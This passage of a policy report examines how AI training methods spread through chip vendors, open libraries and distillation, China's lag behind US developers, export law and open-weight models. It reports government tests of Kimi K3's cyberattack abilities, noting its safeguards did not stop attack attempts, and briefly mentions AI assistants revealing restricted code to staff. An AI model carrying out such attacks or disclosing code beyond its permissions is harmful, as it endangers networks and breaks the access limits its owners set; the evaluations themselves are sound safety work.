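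The equation assumes that knowledge spreads in proportion to the gap between leader and follower. That might not hold if a follower lacks the chips to use some of what it learns, or is too far behind to understand the leader's latest methods. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) gives a reason to expect leaders' advantage to grow. When the best current solution is private, its owner can improve it in small steps, while everyone else has to beat it without seeing it. AI systems that make small improvements quickly would add to that advantage.

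If AI systems do more of the research, fewer employees may need to know a complete method, which would reduce the main source of leaks. But an AI assistant with access to all of a company's code can reveal a method to an employee who was not supposed to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about this. To prevent it, the company would have to restrict what its AI systems can read, and would lose some of the speed they provide.

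## Chip vendors, cloud providers and open frameworks as channels

A training method can spread through a developer's suppliers without anyone stealing or leaking it. Companies that sell chips or rent out computing power don't need a lead in AI models to make money, and their products are worth more when every customer can train efficiently on them. They therefore collect good methods, build them into free software and publish instructions.

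### Why vendors give methods away

If new software doubles the training a chip can do in a day, the buyer gets twice as much training for the same price, so the vendor can charge more or win a sale from a competitor. The vendor would lose that advantage by keeping the software secret. Gizmodo quotes Kari Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that if the company offers the best development platform, people will "choose our platform, choose our GPU".

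Nvidia builds its own open models, called Nemotron, for similar reasons. More than 500 technical staff work on them, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The company publishes the training data, recipes and reinforcement-learning environments along with the weights (Nvidia's *LLM Info*). Nvidia's *Nemotron's Open Secret* (2025) explains that the models also help it design its next chips. Nvidia is developing a version with a trillion parameters (BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026)). A research team of this size can find its own equivalent of a competitor's secret method, and the competitor loses its advantage if Nvidia publishes the result.

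More efficient training could reduce demand for chips. Investors feared this on January 27, 2025, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value after DeepSeek's success. Nvidia still added DeepSeek's 8-bit training method to its software less than four months later, which suggests it expected customers to spend their savings on more training.

Google's incentives are mixed because it sells computing power and also competes to build the best models. It delays some of its research papers, yet it gives away MaxText, complete code for training language models.

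### Nvidia's libraries

Transformer Engine is a free Nvidia library that manages number formats and scaling factors during training. According to the current edition of Nvidia's *Transformer Engine*, the library is meant to let customers adopt low precision "without rewriting a training stack".

Nvidia announced results for its 4-bit format, NVFP4, in August 2025 and described the recipe in September in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. The library's change log, Nvidia's *Releases*, lists the recipe in version 2.8, dated October 7, five to ten weeks after the announcement. The first version worked with PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training AI models. Nvidia added support for Google's JAX framework on November 11 and for the grouped layers used in mixture-of-experts models on December 11.

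Outsiders built on the library's 4-bit code. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), published four months after version 2.8, used it to train models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper's improved recipe reduced the loss gap with 16-bit training from 0.94 to 0.59 percent.

A method from outside Nvidia took longer to reach the library. DeepSeek described its 8-bit recipe in late December 2024. Nvidia added it to Transformer Engine about four and a half months later, on May 14, 2025, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. Nvidia's *Release Notes Release 2.3* credit the DeepSeek-V3 paper. In November Nvidia extended the recipe to its newer Blackwell chips.

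Nvidia now recommends DeepSeek's recipe for its Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an Nvidia technical report, says the recipe has also been used in production for the Chinese models MiniMax-M2 and Ling 2.0. A Chinese company that buys H200s under an American license can therefore download a tested version of the recipe for free.

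The same report describes Megatron Core, Nvidia's open library for very large training runs. When a model like DeepSeek-V3 has experts on H100s in different servers, moving tokens between them initially takes 40 to 60 percent of training time. The library can reduce the time chips spend waiting for this traffic to less than 5 percent. Users can choose DeepSeek's communication code or Nvidia's own, called HybridEP. In a test with 16 H100s, HybridEP sent tokens to their experts in 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 for the standard method. A group with 16 chips can download such code even if it might struggle to write it.

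The library also makes it easier to repeat a large training run whose design is public. On Nvidia's GB200 chips, it trains a model with DeepSeek-V3's design at 1,048 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, 1,024 chips could perform the 3.7 × 10^24 operations used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 in about 40 days.

### AMD, Google and Huawei

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, adapts Transformer Engine for its own hardware. According to ROCm's *Releases*, the change log for AMD's edition, AMD released version 2.8 on April 1, 2026, nearly six months after Nvidia did. Its features may not all work equally well on AMD chips, which use the MXFP4 format rather than NVFP4.

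Google's MaxText can use Nvidia's 4-bit recipe as well. Nvidia publishes instructions for turning it on with a single setting when MaxText runs on Blackwell chips.

Huawei has an additional reason to publish, because customers used to Nvidia's software need help switching to Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 it described how it trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of these chips. In August it said it would open-source CANN, the software layer beneath its training tools.

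### Cloud providers

Cloud providers rent out chips with software that spares customers much of the setup. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, helped spread 8-bit training, whose formats had been public since September 2022. An earlier edition of Nvidia's *Transformer Engine* records that AWS added the library to its ready-made package for PyTorch training in September 2023. In March 2024, AWS added 8-bit training to the software for SageMaker, its managed training service.

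Hardware probably caused much of this delay, because AWS began renting out H100s only in July 2023. In November 2023, Inflection AI announced Inflection-2, an early example of a large model trained in 8 bits. AWS customers had been able to use the library for about two months by then, but it did not include Inflection's experience of making 8-bit training work at that scale.

Cloud companies also publish reference code and research. Databricks explained how it added 8-bit training to its service, and Amazon researchers published a method for choosing mixture-of-experts designs that run quickly on a particular cluster. A customer who uses either can avoid many failed experiments.

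Support engineers are a less visible channel. They work with many customers, so an engineer who has helped one company fix an unstable training run may recognize the same fault at another and suggest the same solution without sharing any code. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much knowledge spreads this way.

### Open frameworks

PyTorch began at Meta and moved to an independent foundation in 2022. The founding members included AMD, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which benefit when the framework works well on their products.

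ZeRO, a memory-saving method, shows how a technique can pass from one company's tool into PyTorch. In ordinary training on many chips, each chip may hold its own copy of the data needed for training, usually 16 bytes per parameter. ZeRO divides this data among the chips, so a model with 7.5 billion parameters needs about 1.9 gigabytes on each of 64 chips instead of 120, before counting activations. Microsoft researchers described the method in October 2019, and Microsoft released part of it in February 2020 in DeepSpeed, its open training library. PyTorch added its own version of the full method in March 2022.

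DeepSeek released some of its code in February 2025, two months after the DeepSeek-V3 report. The release included DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts; a library for 8-bit multiplication; and DualPipe, the schedule that lets chips communicate and calculate at the same time. It did not include DeepSeek's complete training system or its data. By March 2026, Megatron Core offered DeepEP as an option, along with a simpler schedule based on the same idea as DualPipe.

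### From publication to a documented setting

| Method | First public description | Available as a setting | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 4-bit recipe | August 2025 | Transformer Engine, October 2025 | 5 to 10 weeks |
| DeepSeek's 8-bit recipe | December 2024 | Transformer Engine, May 2025 | 4.5 months |
| ZeRO | October 2019 | DeepSpeed, February 2020 | 4 months |
| ZeRO | October 2019 | PyTorch, March 2022 | 29 months |
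| 8-bit formats | September 2022 | AWS package, September 2023 | 12 months |
| DeepSeek's expert communication | December 2024 | Megatron Core, by March 2026 | At most 15 months |

These intervals start when a developer published the method, so they leave out any earlier private use. DeepSeek, for instance, must have used its 8-bit recipe for some time before December 2024. The table also covers only methods that vendors thought worth adopting. It suggests that a useful method can become part of standard software within a few months of publication, but it does not show how quickly vendors learn about secret methods.

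### What the packaged version leaves out

Using a packaged recipe still takes judgment. Transformer Engine can carry out 4-bit arithmetic, but the user must decide which layers to keep in a higher-precision format, and a bad choice can ruin a long training run. MaxText has a faster 4-bit mode that leaves out one of the recipe's stabilizing steps and, according to its instructions, may give worse results.

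The first release of a feature may also be slow. Nvidia sped up its 4-bit code in three later versions between January and April 2026. Even mature software may fall well short of a chip's peak speed. H100s multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, yet a November 2024 article reported that 8-bit training on SageMaker was only 18 percent faster.

Published research also improves packaged software. Agrusa and colleagues improved Nvidia's 4-bit recipe with methods from several outside papers, reducing the extra loss of their mixture-of-experts model by 0.36 percentage points. The largest improvement came from a step that included a new way of rounding corrections, which some of the same researchers had published earlier in 2026. A company with a slightly better private recipe may therefore lose its advantage as the public one improves.

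Nvidia's libraries mainly spread engineering methods. They don't contain a leading developer's private data or the results of its failed experiments, so they weaken secrecy about data less than secrecy about engineering methods.

### What a vendor learns from its customers

To get help from a vendor, customers often have to show how they train their models. If a training run is slow, the vendor's engineers may need to see the model's layer sizes, how the customer divides work among chips, and which operations take the most time. Customers may also ask for features that their next model will need.

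A customer's request for a software feature can reveal a method even when the vendor keeps the customer's name secret. In March 2026, for example, Nvidia added an unusual function for scoring experts to Transformer Engine without saying who wanted it. Anyone reading the change log could infer that someone considered the function worth using.

In a letter of January 28, 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) alleged, citing company records, that joint engineering with Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently on H800 chips. Nvidia told the committee that its purpose was to promote the "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products. The committee acknowledges that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial customer.

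The letter does not establish how much difference this help made. It quotes a passage about the joint design of "algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and a figure of 2.788 million chip-hours, but DeepSeek's public report contains both. Nvidia responded that it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. According to 3DTested, this did not address the letter's claims about how DeepSeek trained its model.

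A confidentiality agreement can forbid a vendor to share a customer's code or settings, but it is harder to stop the vendor's engineers from applying general lessons elsewhere. Some agreements include a residuals clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember without notes, and many software licenses let the vendor use customers' suggestions freely. Contracts between chip vendors and leading AI developers are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell which terms apply.

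Sometimes a supplier has a contractual right to a developer's methods. In October 2025, OpenAI and its longtime cloud provider, Microsoft, announced a new agreement that gave Microsoft rights to the confidential methods used to develop OpenAI's models. The rights were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Microsoft has good reason to keep these methods private, but giving its staff access increases the number of people who could leak them.

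A developer can reduce the risk by writing its own low-level software and giving each supplier only part of a design, but it then gets less help from the people who know the chips best. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend supply-chain checks from their third security level upward, and include compartmentalizing suppliers among the measures for the top two levels.

### Published software under US export law

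American export rules generally do not apply to software and technical information that anyone can freely obtain and share. The main exceptions, such as some encryption code, do not cover ordinary training libraries. Nvidia can therefore post Transformer Engine online without getting an export license for each country where someone might download it.

An engineer who emails an unpublished training method to a customer in China is making an export, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as one. But the Commerce Department's control list does not specifically cover most AI training methods. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that unlisted American technology is still restricted for particular users and uses, such as a blacklisted company or a weapons program. Outside those cases, a company can usually share it without a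 license.

The law therefore restricts some private transfers of a training method but allows the same company to publish it. This exemption protects science and open debate, but it makes the law poorly suited to slowing the method's spread.

Cremean finds that the government has mostly controlled AI hardware, and that its few software controls have been narrow. The abandoned framework of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but not training methods. Proposals specifically for controlling training libraries or recipes are hard to find. A broader bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, probably including training methods, but it has not become law. In its letter, the House committee criticized Nvidia's technical help but did not propose restricting it. The committee asked for clearer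 limits on who may use H200 chips and for rules on Chinese AI models in the United States.

### Whether to control libraries and recipes

The main argument for controls is that vendors profit from spreading a method, while the security risks fall on others. If a method would save an actor with little compute months of experiments, delaying its publication could be useful even if the actor eventually discovers it. Meanwhile, a vendor could share the method with customers it had vetted.

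The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to consider three things before controlling an emerging technology: whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. All three weigh against controlling low-precision training. Chinese developers have produced some of the best public methods, American universities and startups depend on the same libraries, and nobody can recall code that people have downloaded. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective for similar reasons.

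Controls on publication would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government can still restrict code in some cases, but it would need a strong justification to stop a company from publishing a training library.

The case for licensing private engineering help is stronger. Such help is specific to one customer, the vendor knows who receives it, and stopping it would not take software away from anyone else. Officials could require an American vendor to get a license before helping a Chinese developer train a very large model. The requirement would slow the developer only if it lacked the skills to do the work alone, and would give it another reason to switch to Huawei.

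## States under chip export controls: the evidence from China

Keeping training methods secret can slow a state only if the state has no easier way to gain the same capability. China is the best test of this, because the United States has restricted its supply of AI chips since October 2022 and Chinese developers release models that outsiders can examine. Those developers have stayed within months of the leaders by doing their own research, using the outputs of American models and, allegedly, using restricted chips.

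### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in just under two months. It estimated the cost by assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour, and later published the same kinds of figures for R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
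| R1: all reported stages, including R1-Zero | 147,000 | $0.29 million |

The V3 training stages took 2.788 million GPU hours in total and cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this cost excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) implies that the company had invested over $500 million in AI chips, about 90 times the $5.6 million figure, and notes that DeepSeek already had a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the export controls began.

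The $5.6 million is therefore roughly what another developer would pay to repeat the final run with DeepSeek's recipe and data, and finding that recipe cost far more.

The H800 had the same computing speed as the H100 and was legal to export to China until October 2023. RAND argues that an earlier ban would have forced DeepSeek to use the H20, which is 6.7 times slower. At that ratio, the training run DeepSeek did on 2,048 H800s would have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s. To finish in the same time, DeepSeek would have needed nearly 14,000 H20s.

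### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek could have trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H800s, the same legal chips it used for V3. By the usual estimate, training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2.6 times as much as V3. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 2,048 H800s would finish that in under five months. The size of the final run therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek needed newer chips, although its experiments may have required many more chips.

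Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used about 3 percent of its parameters for each token. If K3 is equally sparse and Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its pretraining took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be above the European threshold and well below California's, but both assumptions are guesses.

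Moonshot shared the direction of its research publicly. *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that chief executive Zhilin Yang had discussed the company's work on model design and training at an Nvidia conference in California four months earlier. Users then arrived so quickly that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers.

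The US government disputes that K3 came mainly from this research. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, using more of them in Thailand, and distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that the chips were "likely" for training AI models, which is weaker than claiming to know which chips trained K3.

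### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Within a week of K3's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

ExploitBench contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The decimals below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

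| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

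The testers called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary attacker, the gap between the models is therefore smaller than the table shows.

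### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's overall lag in 2026 range from weeks to nine months. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, but that it had seemingly shrunk to weeks once Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July. On July 31, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated the lag at six to eight months in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

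Much of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, found the model level with its American rivals in one subject and far behind in another. The scores are in percent.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, a mathematics contest | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
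| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity puzzles | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |

Moonshot had no lag on the mathematics contest, but on software repair it had not matched a model released more than five months earlier. When every good model scores near 90 percent on a test, the scores differ little, so the lag looks shorter than it is on harder work.

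The measured lag also depends on the date of the estimate. It is smallest just after a strong Chinese release and grows with each American release until the next strong Chinese one, which may partly explain why the July estimates are lower than the November one. All of these estimates compare released models. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the lag behind their best models is longer.

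### How distillation gets around a secret method

A developer that can't discover how a competitor trained a model may still be able to train on the model's answers. Distillation through a commercial service usually works like this:

1. The developer collects questions that exercise the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It discards poor answers, for example by running the code they contain or asking another model to score them.
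4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers.

McGuire describes campaigns of hundreds of thousands or millions of queries. If a developer sends a million queries, the answers average 4,000 tokens, and the service charges $15 per million tokens, the developer gets 4 billion tokens of training text for $60,000. It would have spent far more to discover and run the reinforcement learning that gave the queried model its skills.

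But 4 billion tokens is less than 1/8,000 of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Distillation on this scale can replace part of post-training, but the developer still needs chips and data to build a capable student model. McGuire, who supports tighter chip controls, also says that distillation lets Chinese companies skip only part of the training process.

The student also learns only from the outputs its developer can see. A company distilling its own model can train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, but a customer usually sees only the chosen words, and companies often hide the teacher's full reasoning. The outputs don't include the training code or the data recipe, so the student's developer can't apply the teacher's methods to its next model and has to wait for a better teacher.

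Providers can hold back particular skills as well. The Decoder suggests that K3 did poorly on cyberattacks because Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive questions, leaving Moonshot with few such answers to copy. The results fit this explanation, but they could also reflect an older weakness or a harder test. K2 Thinking was already weaker in cybersecurity than in mathematics, and ExploitBench is hard enough to reveal a gap that general tests would miss. A better check would compare K3 with the leading American models on equally difficult tasks that the filters allow.

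### The evidence that Chinese developers distill American models

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to create training material for smaller Qwen models. In 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents.

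These documents show that the practice is common and sometimes done openly, but not how much it contributed to any leading Chinese model. The examples involve modest amounts of text, and the American models in them were often well behind the best of their time.

The case against Moonshot is more specific. Kratsios said the company ran an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes like Claude Fable. Those traits suggest distillation, but a model could acquire some of them from the many Claude answers people have posted on the web.

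American officials also raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, but they do not tell companies to use American models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

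An official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress in closing the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled answers could settle this, but nobody has published such an experiment.

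If the official is right, restricting access to the models would slow China more than keeping training methods secret. The US government briefly tried restricting access. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions.

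### Chips from abroad

Chinese developers can also buy or rent restricted chips inside China, or use chips in another country over the internet, to get computing power that the controls are meant to deny them.

Bloomberg obtained financing documents that describe a deal of the first kind. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang for $64.8 million. The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, calls itself a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that company got them. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export license.

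Such servers usually hold eight chips each. If these do, the 256 chips could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, nearly twice the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot can't have trained K3 on them, because it had already released the model. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company wants more of these chips for a much larger successor.

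Bloomberg estimated the rent at about 4.5 times the American rate. For a developer paying that much, the controls work like a tax on training compute. A training method that cut the required compute by a factor of 4.5 would offset the tax. If required compute falls sixfold each year, progress would bring that reduction in about ten months. An American company can delay this by keeping its methods private.

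The number of restricted chips that reach China is unclear. Stan cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. That is a small addition to the 4.6 million chips that Harithas expected China to have by the end of 2025, but the smuggled ones are probably faster on average. Some buyers also face Chinese import controls. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that Moonshot circumvented these as well as American export controls.

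Until recently, Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad more easily. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, explained in early November that American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. The remote-access rule that took effect on November 19 closed much of that gap. A customer can still rent up to the limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 330 of Nvidia's B200s, and several customers with hidden links could each rent that much. It is too early to know how well officials can detect this.

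### Scarce chips or secret methods

A lag of six to eight months could come from either cause. The same lag results whether a follower has a third of the leader's compute or equal compute and methods a third as efficient. If n is the leader's advantage in compute, m is the multiplier from its private methods and r is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(n × m) / ln r

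By Harithas's counts, the United States has about 3.1 times as many chips as China. With r at 6, that difference alone implies a lag of about eight months. A private multiplier of 3.1 with no difference in chips implies the same lag. If both advantages applied in full, the lag would be about 15 months, roughly twice the usual estimate.

| Leader's combined advantage (n × m) | Lag if r = 3 | Lag if r = 6 | Lag if r = 16 |
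|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |

This model is crude because national chip counts are a poor guide to how much compute one company can devote to training. An individual Chinese developer is probably further behind its American competitors in compute than the national figures suggest. If so, the observed lag is shorter than the compute gap predicts, and distillation or unusually good Chinese research must explain the difference.

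Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are held back more by a shortage of chips than by a lack of good methods. RAND notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main problem. If the reports are accurate, Moonshot has paid several times the American price for these chips and looked for more in Thailand and Europe. It would be unlikely to do so if methods were its main constraint.

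Anthropic's compute figures show, however, that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform in about a month. The Chinese government could therefore do the final training run for such a model if it pooled enough chips. It would still need the methods, and finding them takes a great many experiments. Having plenty of chips lets a developer rediscover a secret method sooner, and already knowing the method reduces the number of chips it needs.

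Better evidence could separate the two causes:

- **Models with equal training compute.** If Anthropic disclosed the compute used for a model close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a large difference in ability would point to private methods or data. A small one would point to chips.
- **Followers with plenty of chips.** Some American developers can buy as many chips as the leaders but don't know their secrets. If they trail by as much as Moonshot does, scarce chips cannot explain most of the lag.
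- **Changes in supply.** If enforcement of the November rule cuts Chinese developers' compute while American companies remain as secretive as before, any growth in the lag would be mostly due to chips.
- **Changes in disclosure.** If a method leaks and Chinese models improve without more chips, secrecy had been holding them back.

K3 is a poor natural experiment. Moonshot allegedly gained access to better chips and distilled a better teacher model at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to K3.

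### Whether scarcity produces better methods

Critics argue that export controls backfire because a developer short of chips works harder on efficiency. If it publishes the methods it finds, those methods weaken the controls that prompted them. Secrecy in American companies would not prevent this.

DeepSeek wrote communication code to cope with the H800's slow links, and that code is now an option in Nvidia's training library.

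RAND replies that companies with plenty of chips also work on efficiency, since they always want more from a fixed budget, and that scarcity leaves a developer with fewer experiments and less chance to test ideas at scale. It argues that if a shortage of compute led to better research, startups with very few chips should be ahead of companies that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. RAND also points out that DeepSeek succeeded before the controls had taken full effect.

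Both positions can be partly right. Scarcity probably changes which problems a developer works on more than how many it solves. Slow links between chips led DeepSeek to study communication, and a developer limited by memory would study something else. The critics' argument is stronger against secrecy than against chip controls, because even if scarcity slows Chinese research overall, any method a Chinese company publishes becomes available to everyone.

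Chinese companies have reasons to keep publishing, since open releases bring them foreign users and attention that they would struggle to get with closed products. As long as they publish, secrecy by the leading American companies protects only the methods that Chinese developers have not yet found.

### China's proposed controls on its own technology

The Chinese government could change this. In July it held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the meetings also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

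On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft, Notice No. 48 (2026), that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until November 15. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad.

The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI that writes and modifies malicious code. Other advanced models would need a license. According to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by the commentary account 玉渊谭天 (2026), the criteria include training with more than 10^26 operations, having more than 2 trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Chan notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit.

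The draft has broad exemptions and does not cover technology already public through open releases or academic papers. In its answers to reporters (2026), the commerce ministry said that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licenses, and that selling access to a model over the internet would not count as exporting it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and went ahead with open releases within a week of the announcement.

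As drafted, the controls would let Chinese companies keep publishing their training methods, but they would also give Beijing a licensing system it could tighten later. If Beijing withdrew the automatic licenses, one of the largest sources of free, detailed training recipes could disappear. That would slow groups that depend on published methods more than any further secrecy in the United States would, but it would not slow China's own developers if they kept sharing methods among themselves.

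## Small groups, open-weight models and compute thresholds

A group that cannot afford to train a dangerous model may be able to download one. Several Chinese and American developers release open-weight models, and keeping training methods secret cannot limit the use of a model already public. The fifth premise, that actors with little compute have no other way to get the capability, therefore depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones and how much a small group can improve an open model.

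### Three routes to a capability

A small group can train a model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, or run one unchanged. The table compares the costs, most of them calculated from DeepSeek's published chip hours at $2 per hour. The fine-tuning figure is an upper limit based on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pretraining compute. The running cost comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute.

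| Route | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | DeepSeek-V3's final training run | $5.6 million |
| Adapt extensively | Training the reasoning model R1 from V3 | $290,000 |
| Adapt lightly | Fine-tuning with 1 percent of V3's pretraining compute | $53,000 |
| Run unchanged | One simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $1.19 |

A secret pretraining method directly reduces only the compute needed to train a model from scratch. Suppose a group with 16 H100s learned a method that made pretraining three times as efficient. In a year it could do the equivalent of 6 × 10^23 FLOP of ordinary training, about a sixteenth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The resulting model would probably be much worse than one the group could download for free. To match V4-Pro in a year, the group would need a method nearly 50 times as efficient as DeepSeek's, and matching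 a better open model released later would take an even more efficient one.

Keeping pretraining methods secret can still affect small groups indirectly. If Moonshot or DeepSeek takes longer to build its next model because it lacks an American company's method, everyone who relies on its open releases waits longer too. For most small groups, this delay probably matters more than any effect secrecy has on their own training.

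### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

AISI compared open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking encryption. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while 25 needed one to three years of experience, 19 needed three to ten, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI later gave to Kimi K3. Models made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

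| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
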